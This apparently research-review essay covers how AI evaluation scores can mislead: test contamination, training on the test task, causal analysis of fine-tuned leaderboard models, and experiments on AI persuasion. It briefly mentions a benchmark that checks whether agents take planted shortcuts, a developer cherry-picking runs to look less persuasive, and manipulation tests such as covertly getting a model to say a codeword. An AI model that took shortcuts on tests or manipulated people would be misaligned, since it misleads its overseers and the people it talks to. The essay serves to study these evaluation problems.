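Two explanations fit the results of method 2 equally well. Either f didn't change and the donation test's τ rose by 0.70, or f rose by 1.0 while the opinion test became harder by 0.9 and the debate test by 0.8. The second is far-fetched, but the developer can dismiss it only because there is no reason why training should have made those tests harder. Every check of invariance relies on some tests or questions that the analyst has outside reasons to trust. The formula also explains why proportional gains can mislead, since changes in τ that are proportional to the loadings look exactly like a change in f.

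Narrow training can instead change a test's loading, which is how strongly its score depends on the trait. Suppose a developer trains a model to open every debate with the same polished speech, which wins 70% of the time. Although the debate score looks respectable, it now reflects the speech rather than the trait, and will barely change if the model later gets better or worse at arguing.

Item response theory can show which individual questions a model answers better than its ability predicts. On a four-option question with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1, a model with an ability of 0 should be right about 45% of the time. If a trained copy still has an ability of 0 on all the other questions but gets this one right 95% of the time, the question has probably leaked. This method works when only a few questions are contaminated. If most of them are, the estimated ability rises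 along with the scores, and no single question stands out.

Test material that has leaked into training data is also hard to detect. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks to see whether AI agents take them, reviews the known ways for test material to reach a model. Paraphrased questions and datasets derived from the benchmark get past filters that match strings of text. A developer can contaminate even a clean test by using it too often. If 50 training runs produce equally persuasive models whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2, the lowest score will typically be about 0.45 below average. A developer who selects that model and reports its score will seem to have reduced persuasiveness by that amount.

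If enough developers train on the same few tests, the factor can change. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt describe a treatment that improves two indicators out of many and then spreads through the population. A single factor may have fitted well before, but now the two treated indicators vary together for a reason the others don't share. Loadings estimated from 2023 models may therefore be wrong for 2026 models. Hardy and colleagues find that a model's contributor explains about 9% of the variation that matters for rankings on the Open LLM Leaderboard, more than its architecture does. They warn that the contributor category combines several things, including differences in training and documentation, so it doesn't measure leakage. The finding does suggest that two models may reach equal scores in different ways.

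### Training on the test task

Models can also get better at a type of test without seeing any of its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. The term includes practices that aren't considered cheating, such as mixing question-and-answer data into pretraining or choosing training data by how much it improves benchmark scores. Reports on new models began to mention such practices in late 2023.

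They compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, some trained before November 2023 and some after. To separate the effect of date from that of computation, they fitted

A = r + α × max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN

A is accuracy, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and C is the computation spent on pretraining. The model does no better than guessing until log C reaches cₑ, and then improves at rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate the newer models are at equal computation.

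The lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. The team then gave every model the same extra training before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Both leads shrank to half a point and were no longer statistically significant.

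An experiment on the older models alone supports the explanation. The team fine-tuned copies of them on the same data and compared the copies with the originals. The copies gained 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' natural lead. The team then gave both groups a further round of the same training, and the difference between them fell to 0.6 points on each test.

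The most revealing result comes from changing the format. In the multiple-choice format, a model sees four options and picks one. In the "cloze" format, it never sees the options side by side, and its answer is whichever one it considers the likeliest continuation of the question. ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense) normally use the cloze format, and the team ran both of them and MMLU in both formats:

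| Benchmark | Gap between newer and older models, cloze | Gap, multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 points | about 7 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

None of the cloze gaps is statistically significant. The newer models were much better at answering multiple-choice questions, but there is little sign that they had more knowledge. Memorisation would not explain this well, because a model that had memorised ARC should also have done better on ARC in its usual format.

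In this real case, passing the check would also mislead an analyst who used only multiple-choice tests. Every score would rise by a similar amount, and the analyst could easily conclude that newer models had more general knowledge.

The evidence about GSM8K is less clear, because training on 600,000 mathematics examples may well teach mathematics. The gap would also have closed if newer models had learned more mathematics during pretraining and the extra training then taught the older models the same things. Equal scores after equal training show that the newer models had no lasting advantage, but don't show that their earlier lead was superficial. For MMLU, the change of format removes most of this doubt.

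A test's format can also hide an ability. Every model in the Pythia family scored no better than guessing on MMLU, so the larger models seemed no more capable than the smaller ones. After the extra training, Pythia improved with scale much as the Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 families did. For the older models as a group, training on 64,000 examples lowered the amount of computation at which scores rose above guessing from about 10²² operations to about 6 × 10²⁰. If a model's score jumps from chance to 50%, its developer may only have taught it how to give its answers.

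Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving all models the same task-specific training before comparing them, so that none has an advantage from earlier preparation. A developer comparing copies of one model can add this training as another condition. If the copy trained to change the trait keeps its lead after both copies have practised the test format, format skill is probably not the reason. Practice can also undo the change under study, so the developer should test the copies before and after it.

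### Attempts to raise human intelligence

Psychologists have asked the same question about children for decades. *Raising IQ without Increasing g?* (Jensen, 1989), where g is the general factor of intelligence, reviewed the Milwaukee Project. The project gave intensive help to children of mothers with IQs of 75 or below, from a few months of age until they were six. Two later studies seem to give opposite answers.

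There is good evidence that schooling raises IQ scores. When Norway lengthened compulsory education by two years, at different times in different places, each extra year added an estimated 3.7 IQ points among more than 100,000 young men. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, asked what those extra points consist of. They studied 1,091 people born in 1936, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and all of whom took ten tests at about 70. If schooling raises g, it should raise the score on every test in proportion to that test's loading on g, a prediction VanderWeele and Vansteelandt later formalised.

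Ritchie and colleagues compared three models, each allowing for intelligence at 11:

- Schooling affects the ten tests only through g.
- Schooling affects g and also has direct effects on a story-memory test and a symbol-coding test.
- Schooling has no effect on g and directly affects individual tests.

The third model fitted best. Its AIC, a measure of fit with a penalty for complexity, was 19.1 points better than the first model's and 9.9 points better than the second's. It included direct effects of schooling on seven tests, the largest on story memory (0.15 standard deviations of score for each standard deviation of schooling). It fitted without any effect of schooling on three tests of holding sequences in mind, although those tests load on g like the others.

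This is fairly strong evidence against the view that schooling works only through g. The evidence against a mixture is weaker, because the third model's advantage over the second fell to only 1.8 points when the team adjusted each of the ten tests separately for intelligence at 11. The amount of schooling also wasn't randomly assigned, so people who stayed in school longer may have differed in ways that a test at 11 didn't capture.

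Many studies examine only the factor score, so they would not distinguish a changed trait from changed scores on some tests. In *Contribution of IQ in young adulthood to the associations of education*, people with the most education scored 0.63 standard deviations higher on g than those with the least, or 0.41 higher after adjustment for IQ in young adulthood. This doesn't contradict Ritchie and colleagues, because a factor score rises when scores on only a few of its tests do, as the donation example showed.

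How much we can learn about g from their result depends on what g is. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, a review, notes that if g causes the separate abilities, the evidence suggests that schooling doesn't change it directly. If g only emerges from narrower abilities, as mutualism holds, we shouldn't expect schooling to affect it directly.

The psychologist John Protzko found a different result in younger children. His 2016 paper, *Does the raising IQ-raising g distinction explain the fadeout effect?*, looked at 985 children with low birth weight. Gains from early programmes usually fade, and one explanation was that the programmes had only raised test scores. UC Santa Barbara's *Nature Versus Nurture* reports that the intervention in this study raised general intelligence itself, and that this gain faded too.

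Both findings could be right, because the programmes, ages and delays before testing were different. *Latent Cognitive Effects from Cognitive Training in the Elderly* puts the upper limit on how long gains from childhood interventions last at about two to five years. If schooling did raise g for a while, tests at age 70 would probably have come too late to detect it.

Protzko's result also shows that a gain in a trait can be real without lasting. The general factor rose and then fell back, though people often take fading as a sign that a gain was never real. A lasting gain in a test score may also occur without a change in the trait, since a model can keep a memorised answer for as long as its weights stay the same.

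### A design for the developer

An experiment on persuasiveness could use these ideas as follows.

1. Choose the tests before training anything. The battery needs at least four tests of persuasiveness, on which the base model scores neither very high nor very low. It also needs control tests of other traits, such as mathematics, coding and reading. The developer should write down the expected change in each score.
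2. Make many copies of the same base model and assign them at random to training conditions. One group gets no further training. Another gets the same amount of training on unrelated text, which shows what any training would do. At least two more get quite different treatments intended to reduce persuasiveness, such as filtered data and a reward for balanced answers.
3. Test every copy on held-out material in several formats, with the same prompts, the same number of attempts and the same graders, who don't know which copy they are grading.
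4. Compare the whole profile of changes, and only then the factor score.

The number of copies needed depends on how much chance affects training. If copies with the same treatment differ by 0.2 standard deviations on a test, then with eight copies in each group, the difference between two groups has a standard error of 0.1. That would be enough to detect a result as lopsided as method 2's. Random assignment matters even though the copies start identical, because the order of the data, the hardware and later repairs to the code can differ between runs. The results would apply to one base model, so the developer should repeat the experiment on a second before claiming anything about models in general.

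Held-out tests should be related to the training without repeating it. *GDPevo* (2026), which tests whether agents learn from experience with business tasks, is a good example. Each group has five training tasks and five test tasks set in the same imaginary business. The training tasks contain the necessary rules one by one, and the test tasks combine them in new ways. If the training tasks showed the whole procedure, a better score might only reflect a reused template. A flat score wouldn't show whether the agent can learn if the training tasks were unrelated to the test. For persuasiveness, the training might cover balance in political answers and honesty about prices in sales, and the test might ask for advice on a costly medical treatment, which requires both.

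The developer should also use more than one method to search for accidental overlap between training and test data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. The check compared whole tasks with their full context, since a paraphrase can share a test item's goal but hardly any of its words.

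Testing needs several formats because a model may show an ability in one but not in another. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model in training became able to retrieve individual facts. Once the model could retrieve a fact in another format, it could also retrieve it by the expected point in 72% of cases for multiple-choice questions, 50% for open questions and 32% for sentence completion. Some of the multiple-choice successes may have been guesses, but a developer who tested only one format could still have been badly wrong about what the model knew. A persuasion test could likewise use a written essay, a live conversation and a choice between two arguments.

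The possible results would then support different conclusions:

| What changes | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| One persuasion test, in one format | Leaked questions or skill with the format |
| One persuasion test, in every format | A narrow skill, such as fundraising |
| All persuasion tests, with the same profile under unlike treatments, while the control tests hold steady | A persuasiveness trait |
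| All tests, including mathematics and coding | General ability, or something else that every test needs |

The developer hopes for the third result, which requires two unlike treatments. A single treatment could have produced its profile through a mixture of direct effects, and, as with the two diets, another treatment with the same effect on the average score might act quite differently. A steady mathematics score does not show that everything else is unchanged, so the control tests should include whatever the developer most wants to preserve.

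The last step is to give every copy, including the untreated ones, the further training that a model normally gets before release, and then repeat all the tests. Waiting a month instead would achieve nothing, because a model with fixed weights doesn't forget. The untreated copies matter because a difference between groups can fade in two ways. *Latent Cognitive Effects from Cognitive Training in the Elderly* distinguishes treated children who lose their gains from untreated children who catch up. Similarly, if copies treated to be less persuasive regain their persuasiveness, the treatment has failed and should be applied later in the process, if at all. The developer could have skipped the treatment if ordinary training makes the untreated copies less persuasive too.

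## What fine-tuned models reveal about causes among capabilities

Companies and hobbyists have fine-tuned popular base models into thousands of variants and submitted them to public leaderboards. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) treats each variant as the result of an intervention on hidden traits. It concludes that general ability improves instruction following, which in turn improves mathematics. If this is right, some traits affect others among variants of a single base model, which is close to the third premise of the developer's argument. The paper also tests the effect of instruction following on mathematics directly, by fine-tuning four models, but the results support it only weakly.

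### Thousands of unplanned experiments

The data are the scores of 4,576 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard:

- IFEval, which gives instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words;
- BBH, the collection of puzzles that Kearns analysed;
- MATH Lvl 5, the hardest problems from a set of competition mathematics ("MATH" from here on);
- GPQA, graduate-level science questions;
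- MUSR, reasoning problems set in short stories;
- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

To compare variants of the same base model, the team had to work out which base model each entry came from. The leaderboard's column for this usually lists another fine-tuned model, so they wrote a program that searches the entry's name for the name of the base model, then for the name of the model family, and finally checks the architecture and number of parameters. The program leaves an entry unlabelled if the evidence is weak. It identified base models for 3,360 entries.

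Without this step, the strength of the base model would confound the results, just as model size can. Variants of one base model also share patterns that are hard to see in the whole leaderboard. The team hid three of the six scores for about half of the Qwen2.5-14B variants and then estimated them. Estimates based only on the other Qwen2.5-14B variants had a smaller error than estimates based on the whole leaderboard for 19 of the 20 possible choices of which three scores to hide.

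The method requires base models whose variants' scores vary in similar ways. For each of the eight most common base models, Jin and colleagues found the first three principal components of its variants' scores. They then measured the distances between these sets of components, with 0 meaning identical. Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B were within 0.03 of one another. Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B were 0.23 to 0.36 away from those five, so the team left them out.

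### Finding an order among hidden traits

Jin and colleagues assume that three traits produce the six scores, x = Gz, and that G is the same for every base model. The traits affect one another in a fixed order:

z₁ = s₁ε₁

z₂ = w₁₂z₁ + s₂ε₂

z₃ = w₁₃z₁ + w₂₃z₂ + s₃ε₃

Each ε is a "source", a change that fine-tuning makes directly to one trait, and s is the typical size of that change. Changing z₁ also changes z₂ and z₃, whereas changing z₃ affects no other trait. The order of the traits must be the same for all base models, but the weights w can differ.

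Only the scores are observed. The team's algorithm, hierarchical component analysis, recovers the rest in three steps:

1. For each base model separately, find three independent sources that account for the scores of its variants.
2. Look for a single map from scores to traits that is consistent with the sources of every base model.
3. Try every possible order of the sources in every base model, and keep the combination that fits best.

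Step 1 uses independent component analysis, a technique best known for separating the voices of several people speaking at once. Correlations alone don't determine how to rotate the factors, as the persuasion and mathematics example showed. Independent component analysis determines the rotation by requiring the sources to be not just uncorrelated but independent, so that knowing the value of one reveals nothing about the others. The method works only if the sources don't follow a bell curve, because independent bell-shaped variables of equal variance stay independent under any rotation.

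An example with two traits shows how steps 2 and 3 can find an order. Suppose the sources are g and m − 0.3g among Llama variants, and g and m − 0.6g among Qwen variants, where g is general ability and m is mathematics. General ability is a source in both families, but the other source depends on the base model. We would expect this if general ability comes first and affects mathematics with a weight of 0.3 in Llama and 0.6 in Qwen. If mathematics came first, m would be the source that appeared in both. The example works only because the weights differ. If both were 0.3, the two families would have identical sources and we could not tell which trait came first.

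With three traits and four base models, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 possible combinations of orders. Real data never fit perfectly, so the team calculates an "inexactness", the average share of each supposedly independent source's variance that comes from the other sources. The lowest value was 0.04, for a set of four base models. Qwen2-7B had passed the earlier comparison of principal components, but the four sets of base models with the lowest inexactness all excluded it. Choosing the base models by how well they fit makes the final fit look better than it would on a new set.

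### General ability, instruction following, mathematics

The three recovered traits are weighted sums of benchmark scores. The first, which Jin and colleagues call general capability, is mostly BBH (a weight of 0.42) and MMLU-Pro (0.40), with smaller weights on all the other benchmarks except IFEval. The second, which they call instruction following, is 0.93 times the IFEval score plus 0.77 times the MATH score, minus about a quarter of each of the other scores. The third is almost exactly the MATH score.

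Their causal graphs, one for each base model, have these weights:

| Base model | General ability → instruction following | General ability → mathematics | Instruction following → mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.76 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.52 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.00 | −0.20 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.70 | −0.22 | 0.54 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, raising the instruction-following trait by one unit should raise the MATH score by 0.59 points. Raising general ability by one unit should raise instruction following by 2.00 units and directly lower the MATH score by 0.20 points, for a net gain of 2.00 × 0.59 − 0.20 = 0.98 points. All of the benefit therefore passes through instruction following. The negative direct effect is odd because it implies that, of two Qwen variants that follow instructions equally well, the one with more general ability will tend to be worse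 at mathematics.

The names of the traits may be part of the problem. The second trait is called "instruction following", but the MATH score has a weight of 0.77 in it, so a model could rise on the trait by improving only at mathematics. A more accurate name might be "skills that chat-style fine-tuning tends to improve".

In the graphs, general ability accounts for only 14% to 38% of the variance between variants in the second trait, instruction following, depending on the base model. The rest comes from a source specific to that trait. Fine-tuners evidently have many ways to change how well a model follows instructions without changing its general ability.

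### What the data leave open

The weights in the table depend partly on how the team chose to define the traits. In the two-trait example, an analyst could define a new trait, m′ = m − 0.3g, which is mathematical ability beyond what general ability would predict in a Llama model. The weight of general ability on the new trait is then 0 in Llama and 0.3 in Qwen, and the fit is unchanged. Jin and colleagues prove that their method can recover each trait only up to a mixture with the traits before it. For each trait, they choose the mixture that best matches a single benchmark: BBH for the first, IFEval for the second and MATH for the third.

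This is a reasonable convention, much like varimax, but a different one could reverse the sign of a link. If we define the third trait as the MATH score minus 0.4 times the second trait, the last column of the table becomes −0.13, −0.09, 0.19 and 0.14. The data therefore support the claim that the link from instruction following to mathematics is about 0.3 stronger in the Qwen models than in the Llama models, but not that it is positive in both. Jin and colleagues correctly regard the ambiguity as intrinsic to the problem and not as a fault in the method, but a developer reading the graph still needs to know about it.

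Redefining the traits doesn't change what the graph predicts about benchmark scores. If someone increases only the source behind instruction following, a given base model's IFEval and MATH scores should rise in a fixed ratio. Testing that prediction requires an experiment.

The method assumes that its sources are independent, but an inexactness of 0.04 doesn't rule out a sizeable correlation between them, because inexactness is a share of variance. Llama-3-8B has an inexactness of 0.033, yet its sources for instruction following and mathematics correlate at about 0.39. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation is about 0.32.

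A low inexactness value also doesn't guarantee a sensible causal order. When Jin and colleagues applied the same method to three mathematics subjects from MMLU, the inexactness was only 0.02, but the first trait was close to college mathematics, and elementary and high-school mathematics came after it. They call this order counterintuitive. Taken literally, it would mean that improving a model's college mathematics improves its arithmetic, and not the other way round.

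The team also analysed an older version of the leaderboard, which used different benchmarks, and found that the order was truthfulness, then general reasoning, then mathematics. On the newer version, they added Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B to the original four base models. The second and third traits barely changed, but the first became a trade-off between general reasoning and more specialised skills such as following instructions. The link from instruction following to mathematics remained positive in all six models, although it fell from 0.27 to 0.12 in Llama-3-8B. In their blog post of the same title (2025), the team therefore calls this link more robust than the one from general ability to instruction following.

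Jin and colleagues limit their causal conclusions to the four original base models. They tested how well each trait's matching benchmark, together with the earlier traits, predicts that trait in other models. For instruction following, the prediction explains 94% of the variance among Gemma-2-9B variants and 45% among Llama-2-13B variants. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, it is worse than always guessing the average (R² = −1.18).

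They also point out that the method assumes a causal link between every pair of traits. It therefore can't represent the possibility that general ability and instruction following both affect mathematics and are correlated without either affecting the other.

### Who fine-tunes which model, and why

Nobody assigned these fine-tuning methods at random. A careful team with a large budget may add good instruction data and good mathematics data to the same model, while a beginner may add neither. Across many such variants, IFEval and MATH scores would rise together even if neither ability helped the other. Comparing variants of the same base model doesn't remove this confounding, because it comes from differences among the people doing the fine-tuning. The confounding would also explain why the sources for instruction following and mathematics are still correlated in the Llama models.

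Researchers' choice of base model can also distort estimates of what fine-tuning does. Jin and colleagues give the example of researchers who prefer Qwen for mathematical projects because it responds well to mathematical training. Qwen variants would then show larger gains in mathematics partly because more people were trying to produce them. The team raises this as a caution about its estimates of the average effect of fine-tuning, and finds it hard to defend the assumption that every base model receives a similar mix of training. The same concern applies to the finding that instruction following helps mathematics more in Qwen than in Llama.

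The blog post replies that the analysis with six base models found a similar link from instruction following to mathematics, which helps ease the concern about selection. This reply is fairly weak because the two added models belong to the same two families as the other four. If people choose Qwen for mathematics, they probably choose the small version for the same reason. A more informative check would compare variants that one contributor made with one recipe on several base models.

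Others who work with such data are more cautious. Kearns, who used the same leaderboard, sometimes writes of capabilities "causing" scores, but uses scare quotes because the data are purely observational. He suggests that later studies intervene on models' internals. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), which also draws on the leaderboard, notes that it is hard to predict how fine-tuning will affect models from different families. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Krishnan and Feuerriegel (2026) argue that developers should use causal methods more, but warn that the logged data they rely on are often confounded.

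### Fine-tuning on IFEval

In their own experiment, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on prompts from IFEval. The benchmark doesn't include sample answers, so they asked GPT-4 to write brief ones that strictly followed each instruction. They trained each model with three passes through about 500 examples, then tested it on all six benchmarks.

If instruction following causes better mathematics, the MATH scores should have risen, and the graph says by how much. In Llama-3-8B, the IFEval score rose by 38 points and the MATH score didn't change, so the second trait rose by about 0.93 × 38 = 35 units. Multiplying by the weight of 0.27 gives an expected gain of about 10 points in mathematics. The last column does the same calculation for each model in the graph, ignoring the small changes on the other four benchmarks:

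| Base model | IFEval | MATH | Actual gain in MATH | Gain the graph predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% | 0 points | about 10 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% | 5 points | about 12 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% | 3 points | about 11 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% | −1 point | not in the graph |

All three gains are less than half of what the graph predicts. The weaker link from the analysis with six base models would lower the predicted gain for Llama-3-8B to about 4 points. Gemma-2-9B improved the most on IFEval but got slightly worse at mathematics.

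The paper describes the improvement in mathematics as substantial, and the blog post reports a "non-negligible gain" for the two Qwen models and Llama-3-8B. The table shows such a gain only for the Qwen models. MATH has 1,324 problems at this level, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of a little under 2 points. The gain in Qwen2.5-7B is probably too large to be due to chance in the choice of problems, but the gain in Qwen2.5-14B could well be. The team reports no repeated training runs, so it is hard to say how much either gain would vary between runs.

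The rest of the results fit the graph better. Scores on BBH, GPQA, MUSR and MMLU-Pro mostly moved by 3 points or less. If general ability comes before instruction following in the graph, improving instruction following shouldn't affect general ability, and here it apparently didn't.

The graph's supporters could reply that the experiment didn't really raise the trait. IFEval contains only 541 prompts, so about 500 training examples must cover most of the benchmark, and Jin and colleagues don't describe a held-out set. The models may have learned to handle those prompts without getting much better at following instructions in general. In that case the trait rose less than the IFEval score, so a small gain in mathematics is unsurprising. But the experiment then can't confirm the causal link either, because nobody knows how much the supposed cause changed. A test on held-out instructions would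 help show how much the trait rose.

The gains in the Qwen models may also have little to do with mathematics. A program grades the MATH answers and may reject a correct answer in the wrong format. Jin and colleagues suggest that instruction following helps because mathematical tasks require correct formatting and a correct reading of the problem. The blog post adds that some improvements on MATH after fine-tuning may not reflect better mathematical reasoning. If so, the last arrow in the graph points to a test score rather than a trait. A grader that accepts correct answers in any format could show how much of the gain comes from formatting.

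The experiment also lacks a control group trained on the same number of short GPT-4 answers to ordinary questions. Any brief training on clean answers might teach a base model to stop rambling and give a final answer, which could raise its mathematics score by a few points.

As further evidence, Jin and colleagues use the average scores of instruction-tuned models on the leaderboard, excluding those specialised in mathematics. The gains in MATH are larger here: 6 points for Llama-3-8B, 10 for Qwen2.5-7B and 26 for Qwen2.5-14B. The graph predicts gains of about 12, 20 and 34. Its predictions are closer for these models than for the deliberately trained ones, probably because these models resemble those it was fitted to. However, general instruction tuning often includes worked mathematics problems, so these results don't isolate the effect of better instruction following.

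### Why general ability is harder to change

Jin and colleagues also find that general ability depends mostly on pretraining computation, while instruction following responds to later training. For officially released models, they fitted each benchmark score Y with

Y = L / (1 + exp(−k(log C − log C₀))) + αT + b

where C is the computation spent on pretraining and T is 1 for fine-tuned models and 0 for base models. The first term is an S-curve that rises with computation, and α is the number of points that fine-tuning adds.

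| Benchmark | Variance explained | Points added by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 60% | −4.1 |
| BBH | 57% | −1.7 |
| GPQA | 48% | −2.2 |
| MATH | 41% | 0.7 |
| IFEval | 36% | 12.8 |
| MUSR | 18% | 1.7 |

A small experiment supports the contrast between BBH and IFEval. Fine-tuning models on BBH improved their BBH scores only marginally, even on the same test questions, while similar training on IFEval raised IFEval scores by 17 to 47 points. Some of this difference may be due to elicitation. A base model that has learned only to continue text will often fail to follow instructions it could easily follow, so a little training helps a lot, whereas most BBH puzzles can't be solved just by answering in the right style.

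Jin and colleagues therefore advise developers with enough computing power to concentrate on pretraining, because gains in general ability should also improve instruction following and mathematics. This advice treats differences between base models and differences among variants of one base model as the same trait. Pretraining computation explains why some base models are better than others, but the causal graph describes variants of one base model, which all had the same pretraining. Pretraining computation therefore can't explain any of the variation in "general ability" among variants of Llama-3-8B.

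Much of that variation probably comes from fine-tuning that damaged the model. Some leaderboard entries have a lower average score than their base model, and a botched fine-tune can easily make a model worse at everything. When the team removed these entries, BBH and MMLU-Pro scores varied much less. The team considered the overall pattern similar, but the largest inexactness rose from 0.04 to 0.13, and the weight of general ability on instruction following in Qwen2.5-14B went from 1.70 to −0.18. The link from instruction following to mathematics no longer had the same sign in all four base models.

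Removing models because of their average score creates its own bias. A variant that is poor at mathematics stays in the sample only if it is good at something else, which lowers the correlations between abilities. So the filtered graph isn't necessarily more accurate. But if the general trait among variants of the same base model largely measures how badly people have damaged each variant, the graph describes what happens when general ability falls and provides little evidence about what more pretraining would do.

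The finding that general ability resists later training may also be out of date, because the leaderboard closed in March 2025 and contains few models that had long reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The fine-tuning experiments were also small. They show that a few hundred examples can change how a model follows instructions and that brief training on BBH did little for reasoning, but not what a much larger training run could do.

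## Attempts to change persuasiveness

Experiments on persuasion avoid much of the confounding in the leaderboard data. In several large ones, researchers randomly assigned each participant a model, prompt or training method, then measured how much the participant's opinion changed. The results show that developers can change how persuasive a model is in political conversations. It is much less clear that the same changes would carry over to sales, donations or debates.

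### How researchers measure persuasion

Most experiments measure shifts in stated opinion. Participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talk to an AI model, and rate the statement again. A control group has no persuasive conversation, or chats with a model about something neutral. The persuasive effect is

effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

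If the two averages are 59 and 50, the effect is 9 percentage points. Without a control group, researchers could mistake ordinary drift between two ratings for persuasion.

Some researchers measure actions instead, such as whether participants sign a real petition or give part of their payment to charity. Others compare AI models with human persuaders who argue for the same positions. Automated tests replace the audience with another language model, which is cheaper and lets researchers study scams that would be unethical to try on people.

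Persuasiveness scores depend on the audience and the topic as well as the model. In *A Thousand Faces* (2026), the same model using the same method succeeded 37% of the time with a new set of simulated people, and between 89% and 100% of the time on three older benchmarks. The benchmarks also define success differently, so the audience may not explain the whole gap. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) estimates that the effect of an average-sized model varies across political issues with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

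Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled studies that compared models with human persuaders. They attributed about 76% of the variation in results to differences between the studies rather than chance. They tested separately whether the model, the conversation design or the subject explained these differences, and none did, but they had few studies.

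A model's willingness to attempt persuasion also affects its score. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, score a refusal as zero, the same as an attempt that persuades nobody. A model that declines to play a con artist therefore appears unpersuasive, even if it would be persuasive in that role.

### Whether the tests share a factor

No published factor analysis appears to have isolated a persuasiveness factor. Most of the batteries described earlier test knowledge, reasoning or safety, so they were very unlikely to produce one.

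The closest substitute is the comparison by Dementaviciute and colleagues, who ran nine automated persuasion tests on the same 15 models. In one test, the model tries to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat. In others, it argues for a false claim, persuades another model to make a donation, or gets another model to say a codeword without that model noticing. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

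Among the eight tests with reliable scores, the average rank correlation was 0.25. If every pair had correlated at 0.25, the first principal component would account for 34% of the variance. Random scores for 15 models on eight tests would typically give about 30%. The sample is too small for a proper factor analysis, but the results provide little support for a strong common factor.

Refusals explain part of the disagreement between tests. They lower the average correlation by about a quarter, so without them it would still be only about 0.33. The type of task seems to matter more. Scores on tests of rational persuasion, which relies on open argument, correlate moderately with one another, but scores on manipulation tests don't correlate with those or with one another. Most of the rational persuasion tests also correlate with general capability, so any factor behind them might just be the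 general factor. Dementaviciute and colleagues had only eight tests, so they treat this pattern as indicative.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) measures how often models manipulate, which is a propensity rather than an ability. Across five tasks, the average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.055, and the most manipulative model in debates was the least manipulative in sales. The study had only six models, so any single correlation has a standard error of about 0.45. The average over all ten pairs of tasks is more informative, and because it is so close to zero, it is evidence against a general inclination to manipulate.

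The developer's argument therefore rests on an unproven first premise, that a stable factor exists. A score of 1.8 on "persuasiveness" is meaningful only if results on opinions, debates and donations are correlated, which nobody has shown.

### The levers study

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. The team recruited 42,357 British adults online between December 2024 and May 2025. Some took part more than once, so the three experiments had 76,977 participants in total. Participants talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions, balanced between left and right. A typical conversation had seven turns and took nine minutes, and the average persuasive effect was 9.4 points.

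The team varied the size of the model, its training, its prompt and how much it knew about the participant:

| Change | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much pretraining computation | 1.59 points |
| Reward model, two Llama models | 2.32 points |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning, two Llama models | 0.26 points (not significant) |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of a plain prompt | 2.29 points |
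| Personalisation | 0.43 points |

The effect of scale is clearest among open models that the team fine-tuned identically on 100,000 ordinary conversations, where each tenfold increase in computation added 1.83 points. Among models that companies had fine-tuned in their own ways, the estimate was 0.32 points, with a 95% interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), although both of those models are probably much larger.

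That version of GPT-4o also beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. The two versions are thought to be the same size, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the gap is larger than the 3.2 points they predict from a hundredfold increase in computation. This suggests that later training can matter more than scale. But OpenAI made the changes and outsiders don't know what they were, so developers can't use the comparison to choose a training method.

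It is also unclear why larger models persuade better. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* tested single messages from older models and found that the effect of size shrank towards zero after adjusting for whether the model had completed the task, for instance by staying on topic. Larger models may have been better at completing the task rather than at arguing.

To test prompts, the team compared a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible with seven more specific strategies. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, did worse than the plain instruction. So did deep canvassing, in which the model first asks about the listener's views.

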